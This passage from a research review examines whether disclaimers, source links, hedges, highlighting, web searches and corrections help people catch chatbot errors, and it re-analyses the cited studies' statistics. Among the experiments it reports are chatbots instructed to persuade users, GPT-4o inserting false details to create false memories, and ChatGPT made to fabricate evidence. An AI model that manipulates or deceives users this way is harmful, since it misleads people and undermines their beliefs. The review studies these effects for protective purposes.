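| d′ | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

People followed wrong advice less often in all three modified forms. With highlighting and implicit answers, they also followed right advice less often, although those drops could be due to chance. The disclaimer did not reduce how often people followed right advice, and it was the only change that significantly improved Bo and colleagues' measure of appropriate reliance, the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. This ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62.

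The disclaimer also affected confidence. Across all groups, people's confidence in their logic answers rose more when they made the wrong choice about the advice than when they made the right one. But when people in the disclaimer group followed the advice, their confidence rose less when the advice was wrong than when it was right.

The evidence that the disclaimer worked is limited. The positive result comes from two logic questions and was the only significant one among 12 tests of the same ratio (p = 0.04). In the jar task, people who saw the disclaimer moved less towards the advice but were not significantly better at telling good advice from bad. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups in either task. People also spent about as long on advice with a disclaimer as on plain advice, which is surprising if the disclaimer worked by making them think harder.

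The implicit answer took more time. In the jar task, participants had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, and the share who moved towards good advice at all fell from 91% to 67%. Some apparently ignored the advice because working it out was too much trouble.

The disclaimer told participants to verify the advice, but Bo and colleagues had asked them not to consult outside sources, so the experiment couldn't show whether a disclaimer leads people to look anything up.

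A more forceful instruction doesn't necessarily work better. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) report four experiments in which 131 people sorted abstract shapes or judged whether pictures were real. All received advice that supposedly came from an AI system, and for part of the session much of it was wrong. Some participants were told to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice. These instructions did not improve performance on signal detection measures and, if anything, made it worse. The two groups did not differ in self-reported trust or distrust, so the instructions may not have made people more distrustful as intended. Sorting pictures differs greatly from reading a chatbot's answer, but the result counts against the idea that warnings fail only because they are too mild.

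### Warnings about persuasion

The clearest evidence that a short warning can change behaviour comes from research on political persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their views on a political topic, talked with a chatbot instructed to change those views, and then gave their views again. In the first experiment, they discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, they discussed one of 15 topics, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5.

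Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced. The warning mentioned honest mistakes, but also said that people can prompt models to persuade or manipulate, and that models may emphasise one side of an issue. Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%).

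The effect was modest in absolute terms because the chatbots hadn't moved people very far. Without a warning, views shifted by an average of about eight points on a 100-point scale, and the pooled reduction was about two points. The preregistered analysis of the first experiment found a clear reduction of 1.8 points. In the second, the general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this gave no detectable extra protection.

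Resisting persuasion is different from spotting a false fact, and attitude change doesn't show whether people rejected false claims more often than true ones. The chatbot always argued for one side, so a participant who ignored everything it wrote would have appeared perfectly resistant. Someone who ignored ordinary answers in the same way would avoid being misled by errors but would also learn nothing. A chatbot can also persuade people with only true statements if it leaves out the other side.

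The situation differs in two other ways. First, the chatbot nearly always argued against the participant's own view, so the warning gave people a reason to dismiss something they already disliked. A user who asks for a reference and gets an invented one has less reason to object, because they got what they wanted. Second, the warning described one-sided argument, a tactic participants could recognise as the conversation went on, whereas a single wrong date has no comparable pattern to look for.

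Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs. They found no significant fall in general trust in AI, and they take this as a sign that the protection was at least partly specific to persuasion. This result is encouraging, but asking about general trust doesn't measure whether people became less willing to accept correct information. The experiments do show that people can take in a short warning and act on it during a conversation, which makes it harder to argue that notices fail simply because nobody reads them.

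### Trust, caution and noticed errors

Some researchers measure how a warning changes people's attitude to chatbots in general. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed 500 US adults five example conversations about health. The 116 people in the comparison group saw the usual short notice on the screen. The other 384 first read a series of cards that explained particular risks with examples. Some versions of the cards also explained how language models produce those risks.

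People who read the cards rated their trust in chatbots for health information at 2.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.13 among those who saw only the notice. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than general ones. But the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot. Average confidence was 3.85 among people who read the cards and 3.97 in the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance.

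Greater confidence would not necessarily have been better. In the comparison group, the people who understood language models least reported the most confidence in deciding when to rely on them. The experiment didn't test whether participants could recognise a wrong answer, and every group received a warning, so it can't show what the short notice does by itself.

Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted a chatbot more did worse when its answer was wrong and better when it was right. If trust caused these differences, a warning that lowers trust in every answer would prevent some mistakes and cause others. Which effect is larger depends partly on how often the chatbot is wrong. As models become more accurate, the same drop in trust leads people to reject more right answers for each mistake it prevents.

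A warning might still be useful if it sent people to a better source. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people about 15 short medical conversations, seven of which included a disclaimer. The disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. The conversations also differed in accuracy and tone, and the disclaimers varied in wording, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a warning.

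Evidence from everyday use is scarcer. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed students and staff at a German university that had its own chatbot. The university's chatbot showed a warning about false information only on the login page, while ChatGPT kept its notice on screen during the chat. Both ran on GPT-4o by default. Among the 116 people who regularly used both, the average score for noticing hallucinations was 3.23 out of 5 for the university's chatbot and 3.85 for ChatGPT.

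People may have noticed fewer errors because they had no constant reminder that the chatbot could be wrong. Hannig and colleagues put 50 test questions to both systems to check whether the university's chatbot was simply more accurate. The university's chatbot gave 25 hallucinated answers and ChatGPT gave 19. The difference could be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that the university's chatbot made fewer errors.

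The survey can't isolate the effect of the warning because the two systems also differed in other ways. The university's chatbot carried the university's name and colours, which may have made people less suspicious. In addition, 67% used ChatGPT to search for information, compared with 53% for the university's chatbot, and searching gives a chatbot more opportunities to state false facts than polishing a text does. Reported caution, such as checking important information elsewhere, was almost the same for both systems, at 4.18 and 4.13. If the persistent notice made ChatGPT users more careful, they didn't report it, although the questions about caution formed an unreliable scale.

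### How far the 2026 review supports its conclusion

Blanchard and colleagues conclude in their June 2026 review that general warnings have the "weakest and most mixed effects" of the measures they examined. They see more promise in source links and other features that make an answer easier to check. They also favour telling users where a system tends to fail. In one study they reviewed, this information helped people detect errors in three kinds of task.

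Only three of the 18 studies in the review's table tested a general warning, and they hardly amount to a fair test. In Kıyak and colleagues' trial, the advice wasn't clearly wrong. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, the disclaimer did better on the logic questions than highlighting or an implicit answer did. In the third study, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing and colleagues (2025) placed ChatGPT's standard notice after a misleading article. But the review quotes that study's result for a different message, which people read before the article and which was meant to discredit AI as a source.

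This evidence can fairly be called "mixed", but it gives little support for calling warnings the "weakest" measure. Ranking warnings below other measures requires comparing them on the same task, as Bo and colleagues and Spearing and colleagues did. Bo and colleagues' results on the logic questions contradict that ranking, and the review doesn't report how the disclaimer compared with the other measures in Spearing and colleagues' study. The table also leaves out Nahar and colleagues, who found that a warning helped people rate false answers more accurately without lowering their ratings of true ones. The persuasion experiments appeared after the review. Including them and Nahar and colleagues' study would make the evidence more favourable to warnings, though still mixed.

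The review makes a stronger case when it criticizes what researchers measure. It classifies all three studies of general warnings as examining only reliance. When a warning made no difference to the medical students' diagnoses, the students may have overlooked it, doubted ChatGPT's advice just as much without it, or reconsidered and reached the same diagnosis. Counting changed diagnoses can't distinguish between these explanations, and each would call for a different change to the warning.

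## How sources, highlighted doubts and web searches help people check a claim

A general warning leaves the reader to work out which statement is wrong. Claim-level cues, such as a source link, a phrase like "I'm not sure" or a coloured highlight, narrow this down because each is attached to a particular statement. The reader still has to notice the cue, act on it, find relevant evidence and interpret it correctly. Someone who opens a link but keeps the wrong answer has tried to check the claim but failed.

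### Explanations and source links

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight hard factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta suggested an answer to each question. The researchers prepared Theta's answers with ChatGPT and the search tool Perplexity, and made half of them wrong. An answer could come with a one-paragraph explanation, three source links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were not allowed to search the web.

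| | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a right answer | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
| Final answers correct | 45% | 48% | 53% | 52% |
| d′ | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The last two rows are calculated from the first two, counting each rejection of a wrong answer as a hit. Without sources, d′ is below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to seem more plausible than its right ones.

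Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. Sources therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but people were still close to chance, and with sources alone they agreed with more than two thirds of the wrong answers. Chatbots usually explain their answers, so it is more realistic to compare an explanation alone with an explanation plus sources. Adding sources to an explanation only reduced agreement with wrong answers from 83% to 77%.

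One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, while 45 opened one on every question that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link ended with the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who did not. Opening links roughly doubled the time spent on a question, from 1.1 minutes to 2.1.

So 63% of the attempted checks on wrong answers failed, although the links led to real, relevant pages with mostly accurate information. Checking may have helped even less than the 13-point advantage suggests, because people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to open a link.

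In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people put questions to ChatGPT itself. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the first square held one grain and each later square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. One participant accepted its answer at first, then opened the sources, found the error and gave the right number. Questioning ChatGPT further was less useful. In a second round, participants tried prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong", and corrected only three of the about 11 answers they had got wrong.

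Explanations for wrong answers sometimes contain contradictions that reveal the error. Theta's explanation for the Brazil question included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, but it also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves in this way, and none of the right ones did. People agreed with 70% of the self-contradictory answers and 83% of the consistent wrong ones. Careful reading was enough to spot the contradictions, but most people missed them or accepted the answer anyway. Only three questions had self-contradictory explanations, and the researchers had not planted the contradictions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference.

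### Links that do not support the claim

Some people treat a link as evidence. In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment, 29 participants wrote that they had rejected answers for lacking sources, although the researchers had assigned sources regardless of whether the answer was right. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when they were random. Trust was lower when people checked the citations, though distrust may have prompted some of the checking.

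A program can easily check whether a link works, but a working link may have nothing to do with the claim. *HILL* (Leiser, Eckhardt and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that asks ChatGPT for web addresses to support its answer and shows only those that load. In early trials, this removed about half of the addresses. Each working link raises the confidence score shown to the user, even though the prototype doesn't check whether the page supports the answer.

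*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, cites an estimate that about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations don't support the answer. In the paper's pilot, six people took a quiz with a chatbot whose citations sometimes led to unrelated pages. After opening a source, participants adopted the chatbot's answer 58% of the time if the page supported it and 16% of the time if it didn't.

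Rejecting an answer because its citation is irrelevant is sensible, but an unsupported answer can still be correct. Half of the chatbot's answers in this quiz were correct, and the researchers tried to balance right and wrong answers across the two kinds of citation. A participant who rejected every answer with an irrelevant citation would therefore have rejected about as many right answers as wrong ones. They would have needed another source to tell them apart, which the rules didn't allow.

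### Expressed uncertainty

A hedge takes readers almost no effort to take in because it is part of the sentence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases. The rate was zero for "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". People respond to such wording, but not always as a writer might expect. The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" but 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's".

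A hedge helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if it appears more often on wrong answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared readers' confidence in an answer with the model's confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen option. For short trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Readers saw only the answer and an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

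The study measured the calibration gap, which is the difference between readers' confidence in an answer and the model's. In an illustrative case, the model's confidence is 46% and the reader's is 95%. The study also measured the discrimination gap, which is the difference in how well readers and the model separate right answers from wrong ones. Across experiments with 301 people, readers overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the added length didn't improve accuracy.

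Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations in three lengths, opening with words that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. Readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones without looking anything up. But the researchers chose the questions so that the models' confidence ranged widely, and the models got between 37% and 50% of them wrong. Hedged wording would help less where a model is nearly always confident, including when it is wrong.

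In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that current models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average. They are more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. Hedges based on this confidence would therefore be too rare on hard tasks, where readers most need them, and too common on the easiest. Moore also found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, give more nuanced confidence estimates.

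A hedge could also help by prompting readers to check another source. The best-known experiment on this is *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), in which people answered medical questions and could consult other sources. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) reports that the experiment's first-person hedges reduced overreliance and improved people's judgements about the correct answer, but that there was little evidence they changed how often people used sources. People apparently discounted the hedged answers without checking them.

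Yazan and colleagues add that people in the 2024 experiment who had access to AI checked less and answered less accurately than people without it. Searching the web improved their accuracy but did not close the gap. So the hedges reduced the chatbot's harmful influence but did not make it useful for this task.

Sohn and colleagues found that participants opened the source on 70% of questions when the chatbot began with "I'm not sure" and on 30% when it didn't. The study had only six participants, so this result is a reason to run a larger experiment and little more. Their figures also imply that when participants didn't open the source, they adopted nearly every answer with an unrelated citation but only about 62% of answers with a supporting one, which is hard to explain.

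### Highlighting doubtful passages

A highlight marks the doubtful words without changing them, so the reader knows what to check. A program has to choose those words, and its mistakes can mislead the reader. In HILL, ChatGPT checks its own answer. After writing the answer, it receives a second instruction to act as "an independent fact checker" and list factual errors and subjective statements. HILL highlights these in the answer and explains them in a side panel. Users also see the sources and an overall confidence score.

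Leiser and colleagues tested HILL on 128 questions. Their published rates imply that it flagged 24 of the 38 wrong answers (a 63% hit rate) and 28 of the 90 right ones (a 31% false-alarm rate), which gives a d′ of about 0.8. A reader who checked every flagged answer would have found an error less than half of the time and still missed 14 wrong answers. HILL used GPT-3.5, and a current model would probably do better.

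The confidence score was much less informative than the highlights. It averaged 83.8 for right answers and 82.4 for wrong ones, so it was almost useless for telling them apart. Yet one of the five interviewees called the score the most important feature.

In a survey of 17 people, HILL also raised confidence in the answers. Participants rated its validity at 6.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.8 for plain ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT writes HILL's answers. Leiser and colleagues point out that this increases the risk of overreliance when HILL misses an error. A reader may reasonably assume that an unmarked sentence has passed a check.

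### Removing or blurring doubtful content

Some users ask why a program shows them content already identified as doubtful. Do and Geyer tested hiding it instead. They recruited 148 employees of their own company, IBM, to read four short biographies that ChatGPT had written about little-known people. Human annotators had checked every fact and found 43% wrong. Each participant saw one of five versions of the biographies. For example, where a biography wrongly had someone "moving to Paris in 1950", one version highlighted the phrase, another replaced it with "[..]", and a third changed it to "moving to another country in the 1950s". A fourth version highlighted the reliable facts instead, and the fifth had no highlights or changes.

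After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct. They could open the person's Wikipedia page first.

| | No cue | Doubtful facts highlighted | Reliable facts highlighted | Doubtful facts removed | Doubtful facts blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 78% | 66% | 78% | 86% | 90% |
| Opened Wikipedia | 58% | 37% | 60% | 59% | 56% |
| Trust in the system, out of 5 | 3.22 | 3.23 | 3.31 | 3.87 | 3.87 |

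Participants judged statements more accurately when the program removed or blurred doubtful facts than when it highlighted them. Neither removing nor blurring them was significantly better than showing the biography with no cue, so the experiment is stronger evidence against this kind of highlighting than for hiding doubtful facts.

The poor result for highlighting is surprising because the highlights were always right. Participants may have felt that the program had done the checking for them. Their lower use of Wikipedia would fit this explanation, but that difference could be due to chance. Bo and colleagues also had little success with highlighting, which made people less willing to follow both right and wrong advice.

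The test favoured hiding because some of the statements that participants judged were errors from the original biography. If the program had removed an error, the text no longer supported that statement, so participants had less reason to accept it.

Hiding doubtful content can also create an omission if the content is true. If the person in the biography did move to Paris, deleting that claim removes information the reader may have needed, whereas deleting a false claim loses nothing true. Correct facts couldn't be hidden in Do and Geyer's experiment because human annotators had identified the errors, but Do and Geyer acknowledge that a real system would sometimes hide them. If HILL had withheld every answer it flagged, it would have removed 24 wrong answers and 28 right ones.

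Readers may not notice that information is missing. Do and Geyer's participants rated the biographies with deletions as only slightly less complete than the others, a difference that could be due to chance, but they knew almost nothing about the people described. The "[..]" at least shows readers that something was removed, so they can look for it. Blurring leaves no mark, and the vaguer sentence can still be false. For example, saying that someone moved to "another country" is wrong if they never left home. The researchers corrected the blurred text by hand to avoid such errors. They suggest letting readers reveal hidden content by moving the mouse over it, which would keep the information available but leave readers to decide whether to trust it.

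### Searching the web

Searching takes more effort than opening a link, because the reader has to choose among results and judge the pages, but it can turn up evidence that the chatbot did not select. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 US adults rated the accuracy of nine chatbot answers from 1 to 5. A third of the answers were genuine, a third contained a minor hallucination and a third contained a major one. One group saw only the answers, another also saw three Google results for each question, and the last group had to run a search and upload a screenshot of the results.

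| Average rating | No search | Fixed results | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor hallucinations | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major hallucinations | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| The chatbot overall | 3.55 | 3.34 | 3.33 |

Both kinds of search made people more doubtful of false answers. Only people who searched for themselves also became more confident in genuine answers, although the two sets of results were equally relevant and accurate. The researchers suggest that people discount evidence when a chatbot uses it to confirm its own answer. The gap in ratings between genuine answers and minor hallucinations roughly doubled, from 0.32 points to 0.62 with fixed results and 0.74 when people searched for themselves. People who had just searched still rated minor hallucinations above the middle of the scale.

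These were favourable conditions. About 91% of the search results contained a correct answer, and participants didn't have to decide whether to check, because the results were already on the screen or the task required a search. The experiment therefore shows what a search can achieve, but it didn't measure how often people would choose to search.

People who saw search results also rated the chatbot lower, although everyone had read the same answers. The extra work may explain some of the drop. Nahar, Lee and colleagues see a dilemma for developers, because a feature that helps users find errors also makes the product look worse. In Do and Geyer's experiment, hiding the errors raised trust. A company that chose features by user ratings alone would have a reason to prefer hiding errors, even if its program also hid true statements.

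Searching can also make people accept false answers. Huang and Hong (2025), in *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, asked 15 people to judge ChatGPT's answers to 30 questions about Alzheimer's disease, first from memory and then with ten Google results beside each answer. ChatGPT had answered 28 of the questions correctly. With the search results, participants recognised 77% of the right answers, up from 70%, but they also accepted an average of 1.47 of the two wrong answers, up from 1.00. Time per question rose from 39 seconds to 82.

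The increase in accepted errors fell just short of statistical significance. Huang and Hong counted "I'm not sure" as a rejection. When answering from memory, only three participants called one of the wrong answers incorrect, and none did so for the other, so 12 of the 15 rejections in that round were "I'm not sure" answers. Some people apparently went from a justified doubt to a false belief after searching.

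One wrong answer was that tremor is common in Alzheimer's disease. The search results mentioned tremor in connection with Parkinson's disease but did not make clear that Alzheimer's differs in this respect. A reader could find the word "tremor" on a reputable medical page and take it as confirmation. People who opened more links accepted fewer wrong answers, which suggests that reading further helped, though more careful people may simply open more links.

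Searching helps even less when the web repeats the chatbot's mistake. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six questions and let them use any source. They based most of the questions on topics where sources conflict, and used the most common misleading answers in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answers. One question asks which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The intended answer is Colombia, but a Wikipedia list ranked Venezuela higher, so someone who checked the chatbot's wrong answer there would have confirmed it. The number of ordinary web pages people visited did not predict whether they answered correctly.

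This fits the other two experiments. Searching helped when the results usually contained the correct answer and was useless or harmful when they were unclear or wrong. Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments on false news in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true.

People who consulted other AI tools, such as a second chatbot or the AI summary in a search engine, answered more accurately. Yazan and colleagues conclude that checking with another AI can be a useful alternative to searching, but their detailed results support this only weakly. The benefit was clear when the first chatbot was right, but consulting another AI had no detectable effect on accuracy when the first chatbot was wrong. The second tool therefore seems to have confirmed right answers more than it exposed wrong ones. People who used AI tools more than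 others were more accurate, but a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they used them more. This suggests a difference between people rather than an effect of checking.

### Reported and recorded checking

Surveys suggest that most users check chatbot answers at least sometimes. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, only about one in ten chatbot users said they never did. Of Huang and Hong's 15 participants, one reported always checking, six frequently, six sometimes and two rarely. All 15 said they used Google to check.

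People checked less in experiments than survey respondents say they do. In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment, 61% of participants never opened a source. Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to record which pages people visited, and 28% visited no outside source. A quiz for strangers gives people little reason to check, so these figures don't prove that the survey respondents exaggerated. The second experiment may overstate how much people ordinarily check, because its screen had a prominent search button, correct answers earned a small bonus, and everyone had agreed to install the extension, which put many other people off.

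Yazan and colleagues allow a fairer comparison, because they have written replies and a log of website visits from the same people. After the quiz, they asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. From the replies, they classed 33 people as always checking and 115 as checking under certain conditions, while 51 did not mention checking. In the log, 82 people visited ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 for none and only 54 for some. Many of the 115 had in fact checked every time or not at all.

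When people did check, they rarely followed the links that the chatbot gave with its answers. The researchers had made sure that these links worked, but only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited came from them.

Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of whether someone looked at other websites. People with more trust were less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to ask the same chatbot more questions. Yazan and colleagues describe this as an effect of prior trust, but they measured trust after the quiz, so catching the chatbot in an error may have lowered the trust that some people reported.

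Whether the chatbot was wrong made no detectable difference to whether people checked its answer. The same was true in Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment, where participants opened a source for 27% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones. Checking everything would take too long. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of the utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking, and each check in these experiments took most of a minute or more.

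## How people react when a specific false answer is corrected

Users who never check an answer may still learn from the chatbot, another program or another person that it was wrong. The correction can change whether they believe the false claim, what they think of the chatbot, and how they feel. These don't always change together. For example, a historian who learns that a reference is fake may immediately stop believing the article exists, think better of the chatbot for admitting the mistake, and still resent an afternoon wasted in the library.

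### Belief in the false claim

Corrections tend to weaken false beliefs without removing them. A false claim can continue to shape people's reasoning even after they receive a clear and credible correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. If a chatbot blames a plant's yellow leaves on a lack of iron and then withdraws the claim, the owner may accept that the chatbot was wrong but still use iron feed because they have no other explanation for the leaves. One explanation for the effect is that people build a mental model of a situation, and a correction that only removes part of the model leaves a gap. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which corrections worked better when they filled the gap with another explanation, such as overwatering in this example.

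Researchers measure the continued influence of a false claim by asking questions whose answers depend on it. They compare people who saw the claim and then a correction with people who never saw the claim, and count any difference between the groups' answers as continued influence.

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing and colleagues applied this method to text from ChatGPT in two experiments with 1,223 US participants. Most participants read a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. They then rated their agreement with seven statements on the subject from 0 to 10. A control group read a text without the misleading arguments.

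The first experiment tested measures that don't correct anything specific. Before reading the article, some participants read a passage about why AI systems produce biased or invented information, and others read one praising AI. A third group saw ChatGPT's standard notice after the article. None of these measurably changed the article's influence. The results for the notice were nearly six times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one. The critical passage lowered people's general trust in AI-generated information, but the article still swayed them.

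For the second experiment, the researchers had ChatGPT fabricate evidence. One argument cited a nonexistent professor and an invented 30% rise in innovation. This time, some participants read a 77-word debunking after the article. It stated that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and summarised the main criticisms of the theory. The table gives the article's influence as the difference in agreement from the control group, in standard deviations. The figures are calculated from the published test statistics, assuming groups of equal size.

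| Added to the article | Article's influence | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | – |
| Passage discrediting AI, before | 0.60 | 30% |
| Debunking, after | 0.48 | 43% |
| Both | 0.20 | 76% |

The debunking clearly reduced the article's influence, but more than half of it remained. The reduction from the advance warning about the source could be due to chance (p = 0.071). The two groups did not differ significantly, so these results don't establish that correcting people afterwards works better than warning them beforehand. Spearing and colleagues conclude that combining the two eliminated the influence entirely, but their analysis supports this only weakly, because the results were about twice as likely if no influence remained as if some did.

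The passage discrediting AI lowered general trust but did not clearly reduce the article's influence. The debunking did reduce that influence, with no significant drop in trust. A researcher who measured only trust would therefore have chosen the wrong intervention for changing beliefs about taxes.

These results may not apply fully to chatbots. The participants read an article that the researchers had edited to be persuasive, rather than asking a question and receiving an answer. They mostly rated opinions about economic policy, and the debunking contained arguments against that policy, so some of its effect may have been ordinary persuasion rather than the withdrawal of a false claim. The debunking also didn't address the seven misleading arguments one by one, and more detailed corrections generally work better.

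Discrediting a source may also work better once people have seen the false claim. Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024) tested this with false reports about fictional events in *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*. According to Spearing and colleagues, pointing out a source's conflict of interest or poor record made people rely less on its reports. But those sources were people and media outlets, so the kind of source, rather than the timing, may explain the difference.

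Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* notes that most experiments on AI falsehoods have used fixed passages of text. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, describes an experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues that compared text with conversation. Its 180 participants each read an article about Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. One group did nothing further. The others either read a summary by GPT-4o or discussed the article with it, and in each case the model was either honest or slipped false details in among the true ones. Participants then answered 15 questions about whether particular points, five of them false, had appeared in the original article.

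People who had talked with the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and the fewest correct ones. They were also less confident in their correct memories than people in the honest groups. People who read the misleading summary had slightly more false memories than those who read an honest summary or none, but that difference could be due to chance. Conversation may therefore create false memories more effectively than text does, in which case the results for articles would underestimate the effect of chatbots.

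The experiment had no correction step and tested memory immediately, so it can't show whether a correction would have removed the false memories. A correction might not have worked, because a person who remembers a false detail as part of the original article may not connect it with a later message that the chatbot was wrong.

Even a successful correction may not help with the next error. In a month-long study by Rani and colleagues, 67 people judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake. When they were wrong, a chatbot based on GPT-4o argued with them using evidence from web searches. Their accuracy rose by an average of 21% with its help, but their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start. The chatbot was correcting people's judgments of news rather than its own mistakes, and other factors, such as waning interest, may have contributed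 to the decline. Still, nothing in the results suggests that being corrected taught people to spot falsehoods.

### Who delivers the correction

When a chatbot makes an error, a developer can have the same chatbot correct it or leave the correction to something else. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, compared these options and measured both belief and trust. Of the eight earlier experiments they list, six measured only belief and two measured only trust.

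In one study, 120 people chatted for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and told them its favourite cuisine was Italian. Drew also made a false claim about health, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. Participants rated how strongly they believed the claim on a seven-point scale. After more small talk, they received a correction from Drew, from a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry or from a web page, and rated the claim again. At the end they rated Drew.

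| Correction from | Fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

Belief fell by similar amounts in all three groups, but the groups were small, so the results don't rule out a true difference of nearly a point between two of them. The groups differed more clearly in their ratings of Drew, which were about 0.8 points higher for both trustworthiness and expertise among people who heard the correction from Drew than in the other groups.

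Sen and Lee's results suggest that people thought better of a chatbot that corrected itself than of one that something else corrected. They can't establish the paper's conclusion that only self-correction fixed the error "without damaging the chatbot's credibility", because the experiment had no group in which Drew made no error, and nobody rated Drew's trustworthiness before the error. Drew's rating might have started at 5.6 and fallen only when someone else exposed the mistake, as Sen and Lee suppose. It might equally have started at 6.5 and fallen in every group, or started at 4.8 and risen when Drew corrected itself. The last possibility is plausible because Sen and Lee cite an experiment in which people saw chatbots that corrected their own errors as more capable than chatbots that made none.

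Admitting the mistake may be only part of the reason. Drew's correction also added extra conversation, in which it asked for the person's reasoning and answered with evidence. People in the other groups never saw Drew show that much competence. Adding a group in which Drew gave an equally well-argued explanation of an unrelated fact would help to separate the effect of the admission from the effect of seeing Drew argue well.

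The extra trust may also be undeserved. The researchers had scripted both Drew's error and the correction, so the correction was no evidence that Drew would catch its next mistake. Yet one participant took it as a sign that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong".

The analysis also appears to have left out 18 of the 120 people. The main test has 2 and 99 degrees of freedom. The second number is the number of people minus the number of groups, so the three groups had 102 people in total. Other results in the paper fit groups of 33 for Drew, 33 for Dr. Kerry and 36 for the web page. The main text doesn't explain why 18 people are missing. If they dropped out for reasons connected with the correction they received, the groups were no longer fully comparable.

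Sen and Lee also claim that a bond with the chatbot makes its self-corrections more effective. In the self-correction group, people who reported disclosing more about themselves to Drew changed their belief more, with a correlation of 0.382. In the other groups the correlation was close to zero. Disclosure therefore accounts for about 15% of the variation in belief change (0.382 squared), yet a regression on disclosure and three other ratings of the chat explains 82.5% (R² = 0.825).

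The gap probably comes from how the software calculated R². Normally, R² compares a model's errors with those of a simple rule that predicts the average for everyone:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

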